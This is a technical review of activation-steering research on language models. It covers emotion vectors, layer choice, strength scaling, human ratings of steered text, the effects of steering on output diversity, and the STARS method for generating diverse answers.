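| lovely | 1 | 4 | 3.5% | 22.3% | 63.1% | 55.2% |
| hooray | −3 | 5 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 25.8% | 2.5% |

"The train was hooray" is ungrammatical, and the base model gives "hooray" almost no probability there. Strong steering raises that probability to 26 percent. If the context kept its full weight, the same bonus would raise it to only 2.5 percent, so most of the increase comes from normalisation weakening the context. "Lovely", which is both joyful and grammatical, has about the same probability in both cases.

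The strengthened conditioning formula, $p(x)\,p(a\mid x)^{\lambda}$, always keeps the base model's probability at full weight. Both this formula and steering before normalisation can produce text that is too emphatic, but steering before normalisation also makes words more likely merely because they were unlikely to begin with.

Yong and colleagues used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which would hide this effect at the weaker setting in the table by excluding "hooray", but not at the stronger one. DExperts applies nucleus sampling to the base model before making any changes, so it would exclude "hooray" at every strength.

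A strength of 50 could correspond to any column of the table, depending on the length of the final activations, which Yong and colleagues don't give. The modest drop in similarity suggests that 50 was well short of the point where context stops mattering.

### Which layer to steer

Yong and colleagues say they chose the last layer because a simple classifier can best tell emotions apart there. In the main text, they describe this classifier as predicting the emotion category, but in the appendix they describe its task as distinguishing social media posts by people labelled as depressed from posts by a control group. Depression isn't one of EmoVec's eight emotions, and a classifier could separate the two groups partly by topic. Accuracy also levelled off over the final third of the layers, so it doesn't show that the last layer is best.

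Even a perfect classifier would show only that a layer contains information about emotion, not that the model can still use a change made there. A vector added at the last layer can only raise or lower the scores of words, because only the calculation of the logits follows. The vector also never enters the keys and values that the model stores for each token, so it affects later text only through the words already drawn. If the model writes an angry story under last-layer steering, it does so because it drew an angry word and continued from it.

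A vector added halfway through the model passes through many more layers, which can turn it into different words in different contexts. It also affects the stored keys and values, so it can influence the choice of events as well as words. However, those layers may have to process activations unlike any that occurred in training, a risk that last-layer steering avoids.

Measurements of the vectors themselves also count against the last layer. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compares 20 emotion vectors at four depths of a model with 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters. The figures are average cosines between the vectors, so lower values mean that the emotions are easier to tell apart:

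| Depth | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.960 |
| 50% | 0.357 |
| 75% | 0.407 |
| 100% | 0.930 |

Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.93 point in nearly the same direction, so adding the joy vector would have much the same effect as adding the anger vector. The paper's explanation is that information about the next token dominates at the last layer. Subtracting the average over all emotions would remove much of what the vectors share, so the result applies less to vectors centred this way. The result also comes from one small model.

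The best layer for adding an emotion vector may depend on the model's size. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) tests at which layers an emotion vector, multiplied by the output matrix, favours words for that emotion. In models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the typical emotion word was readable in this way from the first layer. In models with 27 billion, it wasn't readable until layer 23, halfway through. The test gave poor results for "guilty" and "calm" even where most other emotions did well, so the best layer for one emotion may not suit another.

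Other researchers rarely steer only the last layer. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) steers the middle third of the layers, citing earlier evidence that emotion is concentrated there. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers several layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing ones where classifiers can already detect emotion to avoid disturbing layers that are still processing spelling and grammar. Dong and colleagues steer every layer.

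These choices don't show which layer is best, because the methods also differ in their data, models and steering strengths. A proper test would use vectors built the same way at each layer and compare the layers at equal levels of emotion. Yong and colleagues report no comparison of steering at different layers.

### Scaling the strength to the text

The same vector has less effect on long activations than on short ones, so several methods scale it to the activations at each token. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* uses a strength of 8, multiplied by the root mean square of the activation's numbers. For activations with 4,096 numbers, this is 8/64, or an eighth of their length. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* uses strengths from 0.005 to 0.05 as fractions of the activation's length, but adds the vector at every layer. For a model of that width, a strength of 8 on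 the first scale is about six times as strong at each layer as 0.02 on the second, although the raw numbers differ by a factor of 400.

EmoVec has an adaptive version that also takes the situation into account. A small neural network reads the scenario and sets a factor $\lambda_c$, and the steered activation is

$$\tilde h = h + \lambda_c\lVert h\rVert\, v_e$$

For a vector at right angles to the activations, this makes $r = 1/\sqrt{1+\lambda_c^2}$, which is about 0.89 when $\lambda_c = 0.5$. The context then loses the same share of its weight at every token, however long the activations are. This improves on a fixed strength, which weakens the context most where the activations are short. But $\lambda_c$ is the same for the whole answer, so the push can't vary from token to token as the effect of an instruction does.

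Yong and colleagues tried the adaptive version on 500 questions from a Chinese dataset of psychological counselling. The network chose both the emotion and the strength, and an LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 100:

| Model | Emotional richness | Completeness | Professionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 76.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, steered | 69.7 | 76.2 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |
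| Qwen2.5 7B, steered | 78.8 | 84.5 | 81.4 |

EmoVec raised emotional richness by 11 to 13 points and barely changed the other scores. Steered Qwen matched Gemini 2.5 Flash on richness (78.8 for both) but scored below Gemini's 91.3 on completeness. The fact that completeness scores barely changed with steering is the best evidence that EmoVec can leave the quality of an answer intact, because the scale covers coherence and structure as well as content. However, the evidence comes from one kind of task, and the scale includes neither fluency nor variety.

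In the printed example, a client says that life feels meaningless and every day is the same. The unsteered reply describes this as "a common emotional experience" and then gives suggestions. The steered reply is clearly warmer, with statements that the client's situation sounds exhausting and that nothing is wrong with the client.

The test also doesn't show what the adaptive strength contributed, because it includes no result for a fixed strength. It doesn't include an unsteered model given a one-sentence instruction to show more empathy, either.

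## Ratings of steered text by human readers

Panels of two or three annotators judged the output of PPLM, the eight-emotion GPT-2 system, and Yong and colleagues' EmoVec. Diallo and colleagues recruited 190 readers, enough to trace how a text's emotion and comprehensibility change as steering gets stronger.

### The readers and the texts

The researchers added style vectors at every layer of an "uncensored" 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which they chose because it responded best to steering in early tests. They used 19 prompts, such as "Describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s". For each prompt, the model wrote one text for each of Ekman's six emotions at each of eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. The text at strength 0 was the same for all six emotions, so there were 817 different texts. The researchers left out strengths above 0.35 because they often made the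 text break down in preliminary experiments.

Each reader rated all 48 texts for one prompt in random order, which took about an hour. They rated each text from 0 to 7 for the intensity of each of the six emotions and for comprehensibility. To take part, they had to identify the main emotion in at least three of five test passages, so they were probably a little better than average at reading emotion.

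Every average in the study therefore comes from 190 readers but only 19 texts. The readers' ratings are noisy. Each reader rated the same unsteered text six times, and the six averages for joy ranged from 2.39 to 2.57, so differences of about 0.2 mean little. Differences between texts add more noise. Average anger dropped from 1.97 at a strength of 0.10 to 1.63 at 0.15 before rising again, probably because some of the 19 texts at 0.15 happened to be less angry.

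### Emotion and comprehensibility at each strength

These are the average ratings of the target emotion:

| Strength | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.57 | 1.35 |
| 0.10 | 1.97 | 1.32 | 2.29 | 3.57 | 1.96 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 | 1.98 | 2.17 | 3.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.20 | 2.34 | 3.21 | 2.53 | 4.11 | 2.92 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 | 4.54 | 4.03 | 4.28 | 3.23 |
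| 0.30 | 3.36 | 4.60 | 4.50 | 4.63 | 3.68 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 | 4.86 | 4.80 | 3.83 | 3.54 |

Readers' ratings for disgust and fear rose by about 4 points. Joy rose by at most 2, partly because the unsteered texts were already fairly cheerful. Anger, joy and sadness all peaked at the 0.30 setting and then fell. The surprise rating fell from 1.47 to 1.18, so steering toward it failed.

Comprehensibility barely changed up to a strength of 0.15 and then fell:

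| Strength | Steered toward anger | Steered toward disgust | Steered toward fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.91 | 5.83 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 5.66 | 5.70 | 5.69 |
| 0.20 | 5.58 | 4.97 | 5.43 |
| 0.25 | 5.16 | 4.66 | 5.22 |
| 0.30 | 5.00 | 3.47 | 4.90 |
| 0.35 | 4.10 | 2.77 | 4.11 |

It also fell steeply for surprise, but only slightly for joy and sadness.

Diallo and colleagues recommend a steering strength of about 0.15, which they say reliably amplifies the target emotion and keeps the text comprehensible. The ratings support this, but the emotion is still weak at that strength. Disgust averages 1.98 out of 7, and about 70 percent of its total rise occurs at higher strengths. Getting text that plainly expresses disgust or fear means accepting some loss of comprehensibility.

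Disgust seems to reduce comprehensibility the most at a given steering strength, but much of its apparent difference from anger and fear comes from the scale of the vectors. The vectors were not scaled to a common length, so a strength of 0.20 can be a bigger push for one emotion than for another. Most of the gap disappears at similar levels of perceived emotion. Disgust at a strength of 0.20 scored 3.21 for perceived emotion and 4.97 for comprehensibility, while anger at 0.30 scored 3.36 and 5.00. Disgust at 0.25 and fear at 0.30 both scored about 4.5 for perceived emotion, with comprehensibility at 4.66 and 4.90.

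The highest strengths are not worth using for disgust, because going from 0.25 to 0.35 raised the disgust rating by 0.32 points and lowered comprehensibility by 1.89 points.

Surprise is the clearest case of the method itself damaging the text. Steering toward surprise made the texts much harder to understand without making them more surprising, so the emotion can't explain the damage. One possible cause is that the training data for "surprise" includes comments labelled as confusion and curiosity, and a vector built from those comments might make the text confused.

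### Anger that also reads as disgust

Readers rated every text on all six emotions, so the study also shows which other emotions came along with the intended one. These are the average ratings at a strength of 0.25, with the unsteered texts for comparison:

| Steered toward | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 2.48 | 1.20 |
| Anger | 2.95 | 2.57 | 1.47 | 0.66 | 1.98 |
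| Disgust | 2.97 | 4.54 | 1.76 | 0.26 | 2.12 |
| Fear | 1.57 | 1.53 | 4.03 | 0.41 | 2.17 |
| Sadness | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.34 | 1.28 | 3.23 |
| Surprise | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.71 | 0.95 |

Steering toward disgust made the text as angry as steering toward anger did. The same was true at a strength of 0.20, where the average anger ratings were 2.32 and 2.34. The anger vector's only advantage at these strengths was that it added less disgust. Steering toward sadness left anger and disgust at their unsteered levels. Steering toward joy lowered all four negative emotions, and steering toward surprise lowered every emotion in the table.

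Diallo and colleagues attribute the blending mainly to how people perceive emotions, since steering mostly raised only the target emotion in their automatic classifier's scores. But the classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, so a disgust score near 1 forces the others toward 0, whereas readers could rate a text 5 for both disgust and anger. This constraint at least partly explains the classifier's apparent selectivity. The classifier still confused anger with disgust, as the readers did. Steering toward anger raised its anger score only from about 0.05 to 0.2, but raised its disgust score from 0.2 to just over 0.5.

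The printed examples suggest that some of the blending comes from the texts themselves. The unsteered description of a family's day in the 1980s has bacon for breakfast, spaghetti and meatballs for dinner, and everyone laughing at the television. In the version steered toward anger, the children wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones, and the mother washes everything by hand. Nobody in it expresses anger, so a reader who finds it sad hasn't misread it. In the version steered toward sadness, the children also wear the same old clothes every day, and they feel unloved.

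The family has also become poor, although Diallo and colleagues describe style as a filter that leaves the facts the same. The joyful version changes the facts too, replacing work and school with a trip to the park. All these texts could score well for comprehensibility, and the readers had no scale for rating changes in content.

### What the effect sizes measure

The abstract reports the strongest effects for disgust (0.616) and fear (0.540) right after recommending a moderate steering strength, but these numbers don't measure the effect of increasing that strength.

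Diallo and colleagues ran a separate analysis of variance for each rating scale. Each analysis splits the variation in the ratings into parts due to the target emotion, the strength, the interaction between them, and error. The effect size is partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}}+SS_{\text{error}}}$$

where $SS$ is the sum of squares, a measure of variation. The results for three of the scales were:

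| Ratings of | Target emotion | Strength | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.616 | 0.291 | 0.238 |
| Fear | 0.540 | 0.113 | 0.179 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.346 | 0.488 | 0.108 |

The three figures for disgust add up to more than 1, so they can't be shares of one total. Each effect is compared only with its own error.

The 0.616 is the effect of the choice of target emotion on disgust ratings. It compares ratings for texts steered toward disgust with those for texts steered toward other emotions, averaged over all eight steering strengths. A high value means that the disgust vector produced more disgust than the other vectors did. Joy's value was slightly higher, at 0.618, though the abstract doesn't mention that result.

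The 0.291 for strength is also easy to misread, because it reflects the average disgust rating across all six target emotions. Between strengths 0 and 0.25, that average rose from 0.73 to 1.68, while the average for texts steered toward disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.54.

The interaction measures how much the effect of steering strength depends on the target emotion. For disgust ratings, this dependence is strong, since they rise with more steering toward disgust and fall with more steering toward joy. When an interaction is this important, the overall effect of strength is an average that applies to none of the emotions. Users want to know how much disgust rises as steering toward disgust gets stronger, which they can learn from the average ratings but not from any of the three effect sizes.

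Averaging over target emotions cancels more of strength's effect on disgust than on comprehensibility, because strength lowered comprehensibility for every target emotion but raised disgust for some and lowered it for others. The gap between 0.488 and 0.291 therefore doesn't show that strength harmed comprehensibility more than it increased disgust. In the texts steered toward disgust, disgust rose by 4.11 points and comprehensibility fell by 3.06.

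All the effects were significant at p < 0.001, including those for surprise, where the rating of the target emotion went down, so statistical significance alone doesn't show that steering worked.

### How far readers agreed

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between texts. They also compared the readers' average ratings with the classifier's scores:

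| Emotion | Agreement, one reader | Agreement, average of ten | Correlation with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.985 |
| Joy | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.813 |
| Fear | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.973 |
| Anger | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.758 |
| Sadness | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.971 |
| Surprise | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.157 |

Individual readers disagreed a lot, but much of the disagreement cancels out in an average. If one reader's reliability is $r$, the average of $k$ readers has a reliability of about $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. For disgust, with $r$ = 0.43 and $k$ = 10, this gives 0.88, close to the reported 0.87. The abstract reports high reliability, from 0.71 to 0.87, but this range is for averages of ten readers and excludes surprise. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, who may well see less anger or sadness in it than readers would on average.

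The researchers calculated agreement over the eight strengths for each prompt, and the amount of surprise hardly changed with strength. Readers had little difference to agree on, so the low agreement figure for surprise doesn't prove that people disagree about what surprise is.

The correlations between the readers' ratings and the classifier's scores average 0.776. Diallo and colleagues calculated them from ratings of emotional intensity, although the abstract describes them as agreement on quality ratings. Each correlation also uses only eight pairs, one for each steering strength, after averaging over all prompts and readers. Any two scores that climb steadily over eight steps will correlate strongly. The strength setting itself correlates with the readers' averages at 0.97 for disgust and fear, 0.98 for sadness, 0.96 for anger and 0.80 for joy. That is about as good as the classifier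 for four of the emotions and much better for anger, even though the setting isn't computed from the text.

These correlations therefore show that the classifier's scores can follow a general trend, but not that they can identify the angrier of two texts. Testing this requires comparing scores text by text, as *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* did for human writing, where the correlations were far lower. *Through the LENS* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for steered output, though not for emotion. Forty annotators rated 80 outputs for concept and fluency, with ten ratings per output, and the researchers compared each output's average rating with its automatic score.

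The language model that wrote the texts also scored their comprehensibility. Its scores and the readers' ratings began to fall at about the same steering strength, but the researchers do not report how strongly the two were correlated.

### What "comprehensible" leaves out

The instructions didn't define comprehensibility, so, as Diallo and colleagues acknowledge, some readers may have judged grammar and repetition, while others may have marked down texts with difficult ideas. A text that says "I am so afraid" ten times is easy to understand, so a reader could reasonably give it full marks.

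One automatic measure of the same texts was the entropy of their word frequencies, which is lower when a text repeats the same words. For anger, disgust, fear and surprise, entropy stayed fairly stable up to a strength of 0.15 or 0.20 and then declined, much as comprehensibility did. So the more strongly steered texts were probably more repetitive as well as harder to follow. The study had only one text for each combination of prompt, emotion and strength, so it can't show whether repeated requests would produce the same story.

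The results also come from one model and from single replies to single prompts. In a longer conversation, the model would continue from its own steered text, which could make the problems better or worse. The study had no instruction-only condition, so the ratings don't show whether asking the model for disgust would have produced the same intensity with less damage.

### Readers comparing steering with prompting

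Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, used human raters to compare prompting with examples, two kinds of fine-tuning, and vectors added either at two middle layers or at every layer. Five raters each judged 200 pairs of texts, usually from different methods, and chose which text in each pair expressed the target emotion more strongly and which was more fluent.

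When raters compared methods on emotion, they chose prompting with examples most often, followed by vectors at the two middle layers. But when they compared different strengths of the same method, the vectors controlled emotion more dependably, and each increase in strength made the emotion more noticeable.

Choosing between two texts avoids a weakness of rating scales, where one person's 3 may be another person's 5. But the choice doesn't show how large the difference was or whether either text was any good. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All five raters had co-written the paper. They had presumably spent months with the output, so they could have recognised which method produced a text even if the interface didn't name it.

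The raters also saw only settings that GPT-4o had rated as fluent, because Banayeeanzade and colleagues removed any with an average fluency below 4 out of 5. With stronger vectors at every layer, the model expressed the right emotion in 92 percent of open-ended answers, compared with 87 percent for the best prompt, but fluency was 2.4, compared with 4.6 for the prompt. No human rater compared those two, so the evidence that vectors can express the right emotion more often than prompting, though with much lower fluency, comes from GPT-4o alone.

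Agreement is higher when readers only sort texts into broad groups. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* had three annotators label 600 texts as understeered, successful or oversteered. Their labels matched those of an LLM judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, which also corrects for chance. The steered attributes weren't emotions, and some failures were much easier to spot than the difference between mild and moderate sadness. For example, an answer about machine learning turned into a long row of emojis.

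### Three questions about coherence, and four weeks of use

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to be more or less "relationship-seeking", a related attribute that includes warmth, humour and simulated emotion. In a first study, 297 people rated conversations at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They rated separately whether the text was coherent, clear and grammatical, which is a better way to assess quality than a single question about comprehensibility.

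Ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with steering strength, while coherence, the average of the three answers, showed no significant linear trend. This is some evidence that steering preserves coherence, but a linear test could miss a drop at both extremes, because the strengths run in both directions from zero. If coherence were 90 in the middle and fell to 70 at both ends, the best straight line would be flat. Kirk and colleagues also fitted curves, but their main result is the linear one. They dropped the two extreme strengths from their later trials after finding that these lowered scores more on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

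In the main trial, nearly 2,000 people each talked to one version of the model every weekday for four weeks. They found the model most engaging at a strength of 0.5 and less so at 1, even though the first study had shown no clear loss of coherence. People can evidently tire of too much warmth even in well-written text, and a fluency score would not show this.

The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions also faded with use. In the first conversation, people rated them 11 points higher for engagement than the colder versions, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder versions more engaging.

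## Measurements of diversity across many outputs

A reader can judge fluency from one joyful answer, but must compare many answers to see whether they tell the same story. Counting the different words within each answer isn't enough, since answers with varied wording can express the same idea. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity in both wording and meaning. They compared a pre-trained 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, with versions that had further training to answer requests, and had each write 16 stories per prompt. Between the pre-trained model and the version trained to reason before answering, a length-adjusted count of different word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. But the average embedding distance between stories for the same prompt fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the effective number of distinct stories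 among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

An LLM judge preferred the later stories more than 97 percent of the time, so scoring each story separately would have shown only an improvement.

### Chat models start out narrow

Steering experiments usually start with a chat model, which has already lost some diversity during training. Robert Kirk, Ishita Mediratta and colleagues showed this in 2023 for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, the training reduced diversity both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts.

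Preference training is not the only cause. Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance after each stage of training, averaged over 15 tasks. These are the changes as percentages of the pre-trained model's diversity:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
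| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning model lost most of its diversity while imitating examples from only two other models. The direct model started from that narrowed model and recovered some diversity by imitating more varied examples, but preference training then reduced its diversity by 23 points.

Some of the loss of diversity is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes produces a smaller variety of wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 83 percent of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38 percent remained on a set of programming exercises. Stories have no correct answers, so this method can't separate useful from harmful loss of diversity in emotional writing.

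*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) also found that diversity fell in OLMo-2-7B at every stage of training, from imitation through preference training to reinforcement learning. Its measure of diversity is based on how surprising each new answer is after the earlier ones.

Different chat models may also resemble one another. For each open-ended request, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models, then selected the 50 most similar answers. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 might have come from one if each model gave distinctive answers.

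Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the earlier study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will be more similar than a metaphor and a recipe, even if neither is a cliché. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but much of the original effect came from answering the same prompt. They also found that changing the prompt reliably raised measured diversity.

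That result counts against Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes made while the model is running cannot fix the problem alone. They rely mainly on the finding that switching off the written reasoning didn't restore diversity, which is weak evidence about other prompts or steering.

### Steering toward unwanted behaviour

Deshpande and colleagues wanted examples of bad chatbot answers to train detectors on. They steered OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters toward toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and unfaithfulness (contradicting or adding to a document in the prompt). They built steering vectors in four ways and added them at every layer, at ten strengths from 0.1 to 1. At each strength, the model gave one answer to each of 100 prompts.

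The researchers then correlated strength with five measurements, averaging over the four kinds of vector. This gave eight combinations of model and attribute:

- The target behaviour became more prominent, though only slightly for toxicity, where the correlations were 0.12 and 0.14.
- Coherence fell.
- Answers mostly became shorter in the small model and longer in the large one.
- Sample-level diversity fell in seven of the eight combinations, but hardly at all for unfaithfulness and toxicity.
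- Set-level diversity, measured by compression, also fell in seven of the eight, with correlations down to −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the small model, where it rose (0.73).

Deshpande and colleagues conclude that set-level diversity suffers more than sample-level diversity, but the correlations can't show this. The sample-level correlations use 1,000 individual texts, which vary a lot for reasons unrelated to steering. The set-level correlations use ten data points, one for each steering strength. Suppose a diversity score falls by 1 point with each increase in strength, and scores at the same strength have a standard deviation of 20. The correlation over 1,000 texts would be about −0.14, while the correlation over the ten averages would be about −0.82, even though the decline is the same.

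A correlation also doesn't measure how large a decline is. If the score fell from 0.400 to 0.391 in equal steps, the correlation would be −1, but no reader would notice the difference.

Length could explain part of the result in the large model. The researchers cut the texts in each set to that set's median length, so if strong steering produces longer answers, the set still contains more text and compresses better. In the small model, the answers mostly became shorter, so length is less likely to explain the decline there. Compression is also affected by repetition within a text, so a hundred different answers that each repeat themselves would count as a less diverse set.

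The detectors were a practical test of the steered texts. The researchers replaced the real bad answers in the training data with generated ones, trained a detector on the result, and tested it on real answers. The scores below are the probability that a detector ranks a random bad answer above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance:

| Attribute | Real examples | Prompted examples | Best steered examples |
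|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

Steering beat prompting on three of the four attributes, but each steered score is the best of 28 runs, while each prompting score comes from one run. Only 29 of the 112 steered runs beat prompting. The best result for unfaithfulness came at a steering strength of 0.7, and the same method scored only 0.643 at full strength.

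The researchers suggest choosing the strength by combining success, coherence and diversity into one score. In the unfaithfulness runs, adding set-level diversity to the other two raised the score's correlation with detector performance from −0.05 to 0.11. Coherence alone had a correlation of 0.60, so incoherent text may have hurt these detectors more than repetitive data did.

### Steering toward human-like text

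Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, found that steering generally increased diversity. They generated short texts in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Sundanese, to train classifiers for topic and sentiment. The prompt specified the sentiment, while the steering vectors targeted language or quality. A "language" vector pointed toward one language and away from the others. A "quality" vector pointed toward human writing and away from the same text after machine translation into another language and back.

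They added the vectors to one layer at a time, about 21, 48 or 74 percent of the way through the model. With no examples in the prompt (the zero-shot setting), steering generally made both wording and meaning more varied, especially in smaller models and at early layers. The exception was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

The gains were less consistent when the prompt included human-written examples (the few-shot setting). These are some of the percentage changes in average embedding distance compared with no steering:

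| Model and vector | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, quality | +23 | +22 | +15 |
| Gemma 2 27B, quality | −3 | −4 | −6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, quality | +2 | −45 | −30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, language | +57 | +40 | +11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, language | +44 | +4 | +5 |

Diversity fell most in the small Llama model at deeper layers. These averages include every strength tested, and at high strengths the Llama models often produced repetitive text or none.

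Steering may also have produced some of the increases in diversity by damaging some of the texts. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, language steering at the early layer raised embedding distance by 44 percent but lowered the variety of character sequences by 30 percent. An LLM judge also scored these texts about 10 percent lower for fluency, for being in the right language and for matching their label.

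The evidence for the quality vector is stronger. It had a slight effect on fluency, and at early layers it improved the trained classifiers in 98 percent of zero-shot cases when the best of four strengths was chosen for each case. With one strength per model and layer, the figure fell to 80 percent.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Deshpande and colleagues | Cegin and colleagues |
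|---|---|---|
| Target | Unwanted behaviour | Human-like writing, or a language |
| Models | OLMo-2 | Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 |
| Layers | All at once in the main tests | One at a time |
| Texts | One answer to each of 100 prompts | 20 or 50 texts per label |
| Comparison | Stronger with weaker steering | Steered with unsteered |
| Set-level measure | Compression | Character sequences and embeddings |

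The most important difference is probably what the model is steered toward. Steering toward sycophancy favours one kind of answer. Human writing is varied, so if a model's Slovak film reviews are more alike than those people write, steering it toward human writing should make them more diverse. This fits the theory, in which conditioning can raise or lower entropy.

The effect of steering on diversity also depends on how varied the outputs are without it. A hundred different prompts already produce varied answers, so steering can reduce diversity a lot. Fifty requests for a positive review produce similar texts, so there is more room for steering to increase diversity.

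Both results could reflect the same relationship between steering strength and diversity. If diversity rose under weak steering and then fell as steering got stronger, steered text might be more diverse than unsteered text in one comparison, while strongly steered text was less diverse than weakly steered text in the other. The measures may also respond differently to broken text. Repetitive texts compress well and so look less diverse, whereas a few incoherent texts among normal ones can increase the average embedding distance.

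Neither study changes these factors one at a time, so the explanation remains uncertain. A direct test would apply both kinds of vector to the same model and prompts, using the same measures. Emotion steering is more like the first study, since anger is a narrower target than human writing. It is therefore more likely to reduce diversity, but neither study is enough to predict by how much.

### Varied texts that share a voice

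A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions out of thousands, each of which tends to be active in a recognisable kind of text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered three small chat models along such directions, then checked the vocabulary of the results. In the table, "variety" is the average Dist-1 within each text relative to unsteered text, and "intact" texts have varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequence. The size of the push is relative to the average length of the activations for the prompts:

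| Model and theme | Size of push | Variety | Intact | Flagged by repetition check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AI capabilities | 29% | 1.08 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, AI disclaimers | 26% | 0.98 | 89% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, AI disclaimers | 52% | 0.36 | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, AI disclaimers | 32% | 0.46 | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, AI disclaimers | 63% | 0.16 | 0% | 2% |

Steering of roughly the same relative strength did not reduce vocabulary variety in Llama and Gemma but cut it by more than half in Qwen. The standard check missed nearly all of the loss in Qwen, which repeated whole phrases rather than single words.

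Some of the loss of variety is unrelated to the theme. In Qwen, large random vectors lowered variety to 0.65. In Llama, random vectors left it at 0.90 or above, while a theme vector of the same size lowered it to as little as 0.27. This is another reason for emotion experiments to include a random vector as a control.

The audit measures only sample-level diversity, and the Gemma result shows why that isn't enough. Gemma's vocabulary was as varied with steering as without it, but all 36 steered texts used a collective "we" voice, compared with 6 percent of unsteered texts. The unsteered texts were uniform in a different way, as 97 percent contained a disclaimer about being an AI. Steering had partly replaced one repeated pattern with another, and a vocabulary score did not detect either pattern.

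### Steering outputs away from each other

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to the activations of every output, which can make those activations more alike. For example, two outputs with activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0, and adding (0, 0, 2) to both raises it to 0.8. The difference between the two vectors stays the same, but it is now smaller relative to their lengths, so it shrinks when later layers rescale activations to a standard size.

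Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, give each output a different vector instead. Their method, STARS, generates several answers at once. Before each new token, it collects their activations as the columns of a matrix $H$ and looks for a matrix of steering vectors $V$ that makes

$$\det\bigl((H+V)^{\top}(H+V)\bigr) \quad\text{as large as possible, with}\quad V^{\top}V=\alpha I$$

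The determinant is the squared volume of the shape the steered activations span, so it is zero if two of them point the same way. The condition keeps the steering vectors perpendicular and equal in length. Matrices that satisfy it form a Stiefel manifold.

Suppose two answers both have activations (1, 0, 0). They span no area, and adding the same vector to both wouldn't change that. Adding (0, 1, 0) to one and (0, 0, 1) to the other gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which span an area of about 1.73. Finding the best vectors for every token would be slow, so STARS uses a one-step approximation.

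Zhu and colleagues tested STARS on writing software tests and proposing research ideas. Twenty tests from Qwen3 1.7B covered 60 percent of a program's lines with ordinary sampling at temperature 1, and 91 percent with STARS. Coverage for a small Gemma model rose from 5 to 35 percent. But diversity doesn't explain all of these gains, because a test that doesn't run covers no lines. The share of Qwen's tests with valid syntax rose from 18 to 72 percent. For Gemma, that share fell from 90 to 80 percent, although slightly more of the tests ran successfully.

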